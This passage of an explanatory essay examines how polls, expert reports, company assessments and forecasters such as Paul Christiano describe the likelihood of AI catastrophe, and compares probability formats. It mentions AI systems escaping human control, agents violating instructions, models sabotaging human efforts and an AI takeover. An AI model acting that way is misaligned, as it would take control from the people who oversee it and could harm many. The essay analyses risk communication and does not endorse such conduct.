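| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% | 17% | 41% | 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 53% | 34% | 13% | 1.6 |

Pew found that worried Americans outnumber excited ones by almost six to one, while Quinnipiac found that a third of the country expects AI to do more good than harm. A campaigner and an AI company could each accurately cite one of these polls to support their case.

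The apparent gap between the parties also depends on the question. Pew found 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points.

The polls also show different trends. Pew's "more concerned" group grew from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Three years of prominent extinction warnings and a new clock have not visibly changed it. But Pew asks about AI in daily life, so its results could fail to reflect a growing fear of catastrophe. Gallup's "more harm" group grew from 31% to nearly 40% in the past year.

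In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." Roser reasonably concludes that 73% believe there is a risk, but a poll about concern can't be converted into a public p(doom). "Could potentially" covers even very small chances, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might well be somewhat concerned.

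When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. People who worry about human survival may therefore be thinking of threats such as AI-designed weapons rather than a system that escapes control.

Poll totals also differ when the question is about what to do. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which 64% held that view. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety and 47% said they should slow down, for a total of 77%. Some people may think the pace is about right but still consider slowing down a sensible precaution.

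### Policymakers: mention and influence

Legislators can find public support for AI rules without citing an estimate of extinction risk. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the risk of human extinction from AI came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In the European Parliament, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the sentence about making extinction risk a global priority, which hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed that May. The sentence contains no probability or deadline, which probably helped to attract so many signatories.

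It is much harder to show that warnings like this changed a decision. They can't have prompted the European Union's AI law, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the statement. They may have influenced the rules for general-purpose models that legislators added later, but the sudden success of ChatGPT would explain those rules equally well. The warnings are more likely to have influenced the British summit, which concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models, though holding a summit commits a government to far less than passing a law.

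An official can also quote a warning about one risk and take it to be about another. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. That effect worried Blumenthal more, and most of the Americans in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test would have understood his concern.

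Officials also mention numbers, but doing so commits them to very little. Lina Khan gave her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism, and nobody could have told from the figure which policies she favored. An estimate more obviously influenced a decision if the official would have decided differently had the estimate been lower, but this is rarely clear from public remarks.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition gives numbers for the harm but no probability, so two developers could agree that the chance of such an incident is one in a thousand and still disagree about whether that is "material".

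The only controlled evidence on how officials respond to forecasts comes from subjects other than AI. Numbers made national security officials slightly more cautious about a hostage rescue, and climate negotiators in Paris changed their minds only a little when they saw model forecasts. Neither result shows how a legislator would respond to a 5% chance of extinction. Researchers could learn more by giving randomly chosen legislative staff a briefing with a clock, a phrase or a number, then recording which amendments their offices support.

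Trippenbach and colleagues think public pressure is a more promising way to influence officials than expert warnings. But although most people tell pollsters that AI worries them, it ranks low when they compare it with other problems. In the group's five-country survey of June 2025, it came behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They propose campaigning on harms people already care about, such as suicides linked to chatbots, and asking for safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help against catastrophic risks too. They concede that legislators might respond only with age limits for chatbots.

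## How AI risk reports word likelihood, and one forecast in every format

An official who wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is will probably turn to a report by a group of experts. These reports contain many figures for test scores and computing power, but they mostly describe the likelihood of the worst outcomes in words or leave it out.

### A priority without a probability

The shortest of them is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

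Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sign this sentence, as can someone who puts it at 90%, because even a small chance of losing everyone may deserve as much attention as a pandemic. In the survey by Kestin and Soares, 93% of respondents agreed with the sentence before the Harvard talk and 43% put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% did both.

This breadth probably helped the petition, but it makes the signatures poor evidence of how likely extinction is. The comparison with pandemics could also mislead, because pandemics occur every few decades and a reader might think the signatories expected extinction about as soon.

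### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated people to its advisory panel. Its summary expresses the hope that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act in proportion to "their severity and likelihood".

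Bengio and colleagues give no likelihood for loss of control, the most severe risk they cover. They define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention given how severe it would be.

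"Likely enough to merit attention" could mean 0.1% to a reader who worries about extinction and 20% to one who doesn't. The IPCC defines "likely" for its readers, but the AI report gives no likelihood scale in its introduction or its description of how the authors worked.

The wording has also changed in a way that is hard to interpret. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the January 2025 edition described three groups of experts. One considered loss of control implausible, one considered it likely to occur, and one saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk". The 2026 edition has only two groups, but the new second group is broad enough to include the experts who considered loss of control likely, so they may not have changed their minds.

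The contributors were unlikely to agree on one number, but they could all accept that opinion varies greatly. The senior advisers include Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments shouldn't rely on such figures. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group.

Bengio and colleagues could also have reported the range of opinion on loss of control, as they do for other questions. For example, they report a pilot study on whether AI research might soon make six years of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%, so readers can see how much the groups disagree. For loss of control, they could have used the 10% median from the 2023 researcher survey, which asked about human inability to control AI. That figure has all the survey's weaknesses, but a reader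 who knows them learns more from it than from "varies greatly".

The report explains why the experts disagree. A loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, that tend to do so, and that people have deployed where the systems can do harm. Putting a probability on each condition, as Joe Carlsmith's estimate does, would show which one the experts disagree about, and so what research might help them agree.

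Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, for AI progress up to 2030. They range from progress stalling to AI systems matching or surpassing people at mental work. The report calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities. A minister could easily plan as if each had a 25% chance, even though nobody has claimed that.

### The UN's scientific panel

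In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

The panel warns that AI's capabilities are improving faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gives no probability or timeframe. British intelligence analysts are advised not to use "might" to hint at a judgment, and "may" is no clearer.

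A few sentences later, the panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate their instructions. An agent is an AI system that can plan and act toward a goal without close supervision. Many violations would be harmless, such as booking the wrong flight. But in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, a summary of the report for a technology news site, Shein (2026) concluded that nobody can guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel's own summary says that a catastrophe may happen and, separately, that nobody can guarantee that agents will obey.

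The merged version is probably true, but it isn't very informative. Nobody can guarantee that a dam won't burst either.

The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. But its members affirm broad agreement with the report without having to endorse every point, so readers can't tell whether any of the 40 objected to the word "catastrophic". The panel is more precise about gaps in the evidence. On chemical and biological weapons, it says studies show that AI is gradually lowering the expertise people need, but that the extent of the danger remains unknown. IPCC reports take a similar approach when the evidence shows the direction of a change but not its size.

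Readers can also use the United Nations panel's figures to check a forecast in the International AI Safety Report. Experts had given an even chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The panel reports a top score of 88% in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same problems, but the forecast was clearly too cautious. Readers cannot check the phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" in this way, because it gives no probability or date.

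### "Very low" in company reports

AI companies have begun to publish their own assessments. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage human efforts on their own initiative. Anthropic judged the risk of such sabotage contributing to a later catastrophe to be "very low", though not completely negligible, and gave no percentage.

Without a number, readers can't work out the combined risk from many models. If twenty models each had an independent 0.5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10%. If each had a 0.01% chance, the combined chance would be about 0.2%. A company could reasonably call either 0.5% or 0.01% "very low" for a single model.

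Companies have some excuse for describing risk in words instead of numbers. In older safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior. A company that wrote "0.1%" would be guessing, but "very low" is also a guess, and readers can't compare it with another company's "very low".

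Companies also often say that they "could not rule out" a danger. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This works well as a rule for deciding when to add safeguards, because the company doesn't have to estimate a probability and uncertainty counts in favor of caution. But the phrase is as vague a description of the risk as "cannot rule out" is in the IPCC's reports, so a newspaper that reports only the phrase may frighten some readers and reassure others.

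In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks describing how they will manage the risks of more capable models. The frameworks define the thresholds for action differently. The UN panel adds that developers set these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. An outsider therefore has to ask the company what it means by "very low".

### Christiano's "high risk"

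Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He later led safety work at the US government's AI institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years."

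The sentence includes a deadline, and Christiano went on to define the event. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. His forecast is much clearer than most statements of p(doom), but the sentence doesn't include a number.

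"High risk" mixes likelihood with severity, and it is not on any of the official scales. Most people would call a 10% chance of rain low and a 10% chance of a plane crash extremely high. American intelligence analysts would have to call a 10% chance of takeover "very unlikely". An official who heard "high risk" from Christiano and "very unlikely" from an analyst might not realize that they agreed on the probability.

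Christiano found it hard to say what "high" meant, but he put the chance of takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower, because governments might slow development. A week later, in the podcast transcribed in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He added that it would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions.

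These figures are consistent once their conditions are included. A 50% chance over three years, spread evenly, is about 21% a year, which is "significantly more than 10%". A reader who missed the conditions might instead extend the 10% over three years, get 27%, and wonder why he had said 50%.

The press reported the numbers fairly well but was less careful with the wording. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the risk would be higher without precautions and that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) also gives the condition for the longer forecast. However, "more like 10% than 1%" became "about 10%", though the original phrase could describe the view of someone who believes 5%.

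Wells' article carries the line "AI will probably kill most of us", but Christiano makes a weaker claim in the passages it quotes. He said that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. The most likely of a dozen causes of death can have a probability well below 50%.

### 0.38% and 3% in every format

In the 2022 extinction tournament, the median forecast for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Expressing either figure in each format shows how the format changes the way the same judgment comes across.

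| Format | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.38% | 3% |
| Odds | about 1 in 263 | about 1 in 33 |
| British intelligence term | remote chance | remote chance |
| American intelligence term | none | almost no chance, or remote |
| Strongest IPCC term | exceptionally unlikely | extremely unlikely |
| Label in the Harvard survey | very unlikely or impossible | very unlikely or impossible |
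| Range with confidence | 0.1–1%, low confidence (invented range) | 0.25–12%, low confidence |
| Clock, equal steps | 59 min 46 s to midnight | 58 min 12 s to midnight |
| Clock, tenfold steps | 12 min 6 s to midnight | 7 min 37 s to midnight |

The British scale uses the same term for both forecasts, though one is eight times the other. The American scale has no term for 0.38%, and an analyst who rounded it up to 1% would write "remote" as well. Kestin and Soares helpfully printed a range beside each label in their survey, but "impossible" is an odd label for a 3% chance.

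Only the IPCC's scale has different terms for the two forecasts. Its bands are nested, so the forecasts get different terms only if the writer picks the strongest one that applies to each. Even then, a reader needs the IPCC's table to know which term is stronger, because in ordinary English it could be either "exceptionally" or "extremely".

Odds make the difference easy to see and are easy to compare with familiar events. A 3% chance is about the chance of rolling a double six (1 in 36), and 0.38% is about the chance of tossing eight heads in a row (1 in 256). But people may give very different answers when asked for odds instead of percentages, as the survey of American graduates suggested, so odds seem safer for reporting a forecast than for collecting one.

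Half of the AI experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is inside that range, so some of the experts must have agreed with them or been less worried. Anyone who sees only "3% against 0.38%" will think the two groups were further apart than they were. "Low confidence" is a reasonable label for both forecasts.

A clock reading depends entirely on the rule for setting the hand. One simple rule uses the last hour before midnight and moves the hand in equal steps, so that 0% is an hour away and 100% is midnight:

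$$t = 60\,(1 - p)$$

where $t$ is the number of minutes to midnight and $p$ is the probability. Both forecasts then leave almost the whole hour, and nobody would look twice at either clock. Another rule moves the hand five minutes closer each time the probability grows tenfold:

$$t = 5 \log_{10}(1/p)$$

This gives about 12 minutes for the superforecasters and under eight for the experts, which look like Cold War readings. Someone could use the first rule to calm the public or the second to alarm it, without changing the forecast. In reverse, the first rule converts the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds into a 98% chance of catastrophe, and the second converts it into 52%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the Bulletin doesn't use either rule.

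### What "remote" hides

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Multiplying this by each forecast gives the expected number of deaths:

$$0.0038 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} \approx 31 \text{ million} \qquad 0.03 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} = 246 \text{ million}$$

The two forecasts that British analysts would both call "remote" differ by 215 million expected deaths. One amounts to about 400,000 expected deaths a year from 2022 to 2100, and the other to about 3.2 million. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so a reader told only that the risk of extinction from AI is "remote" can't tell whether its expected toll is smaller or larger than that of traffic.

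The choice of policy can also depend on it. In the earlier example, a halt to AI development that cost $50 trillion and removed half the risk was worthwhile only if the probability of extinction was above 1.25%. One forecast is below that threshold and the other is above it.

Some people reject this calculation altogether. One objection is that 31 million deaths is not a possible outcome, because AI will either cause extinction or kill nobody. An average is useful to an insurer with thousands of policies, because good and bad luck even out, but humanity is a single case. Defenders can answer that governments face many risks and need some way to compare them.

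Others think the figure is far too low, since extinction would also prevent every future generation from living. The figure of 8.2 billion is itself a stand-in, because most adults alive today will have died of other causes by 2100, so the victims of an extinction late in the century would mostly be people who haven't been born yet.

A third group thinks the result looks far more solid than it is, because "246 million deaths" sounds like a count but is a guess multiplied by a population.

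These are good reasons not to put expected deaths in a headline, but they don't justify using the same word for 0.38% and 3%. A reader who distrusts the multiplication still needs to know which of the two was forecast.

### A model statement

A writer who wanted to report the experts' forecast accurately could put it like this:

> In October 2022, AI experts in a forecasting tournament thought there was a small chance (median 3%, or about 1 in 33) that AI will cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. This estimate allows for whatever precautions people take. Confidence in it is low because there are no past cases to learn from. Half of the experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12%, and the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%.

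Each part is there to prevent a particular mistake.

| Part | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| "A small chance" | Hearing "unlikely" as a sign that experts dismiss the danger or disagree about it |
| 3%, or about 1 in 33 | Treating every "remote" danger as the same size |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Comparing the figure with one for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which the same experts put at 12% |
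| By 2100 | Taking 3% for a yearly risk, which would add up to about 91% over 78 years |
| Whatever precautions people take | Reading 3% as the risk of doing nothing |
| Low confidence, with the reason | Mistaking a judgment for a measurement |
| The group, the month, the spread and the rival forecast | Concluding that "experts say 3%", or that they said it after seeing ChatGPT |

The word is the easiest part to drop, since Mandel and Irwin's readers did about as well without one. It is still worth including because some people will remember "a small chance" after they have forgotten the figure. "Remote" and "very unlikely" are poor choices here, since readers who know the official scales may match them to the wrong band.

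Nobody seems to have tested a statement like this on readers, and at about 80 words it is too long for a headline or a speech. A shorter version could be "In 2022, AI experts' median forecast was a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters' was 0.38%." This leaves out the conditions and the level of confidence, but readers can at least see from the second forecast that the first is disputed. If there is room for only one number, the event and the deadline must still appear with it.

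The same form suits much higher estimates. Christiano's opening sentence could have read, "I think there is about a 50% chance that AI systems will take over the world by November 2029 if companies develop AI as fast as they can." This is less memorable than "a high risk", but people will be able to judge it in three years if companies keep going at full speed. If companies slow down, the forecast will no longer apply.
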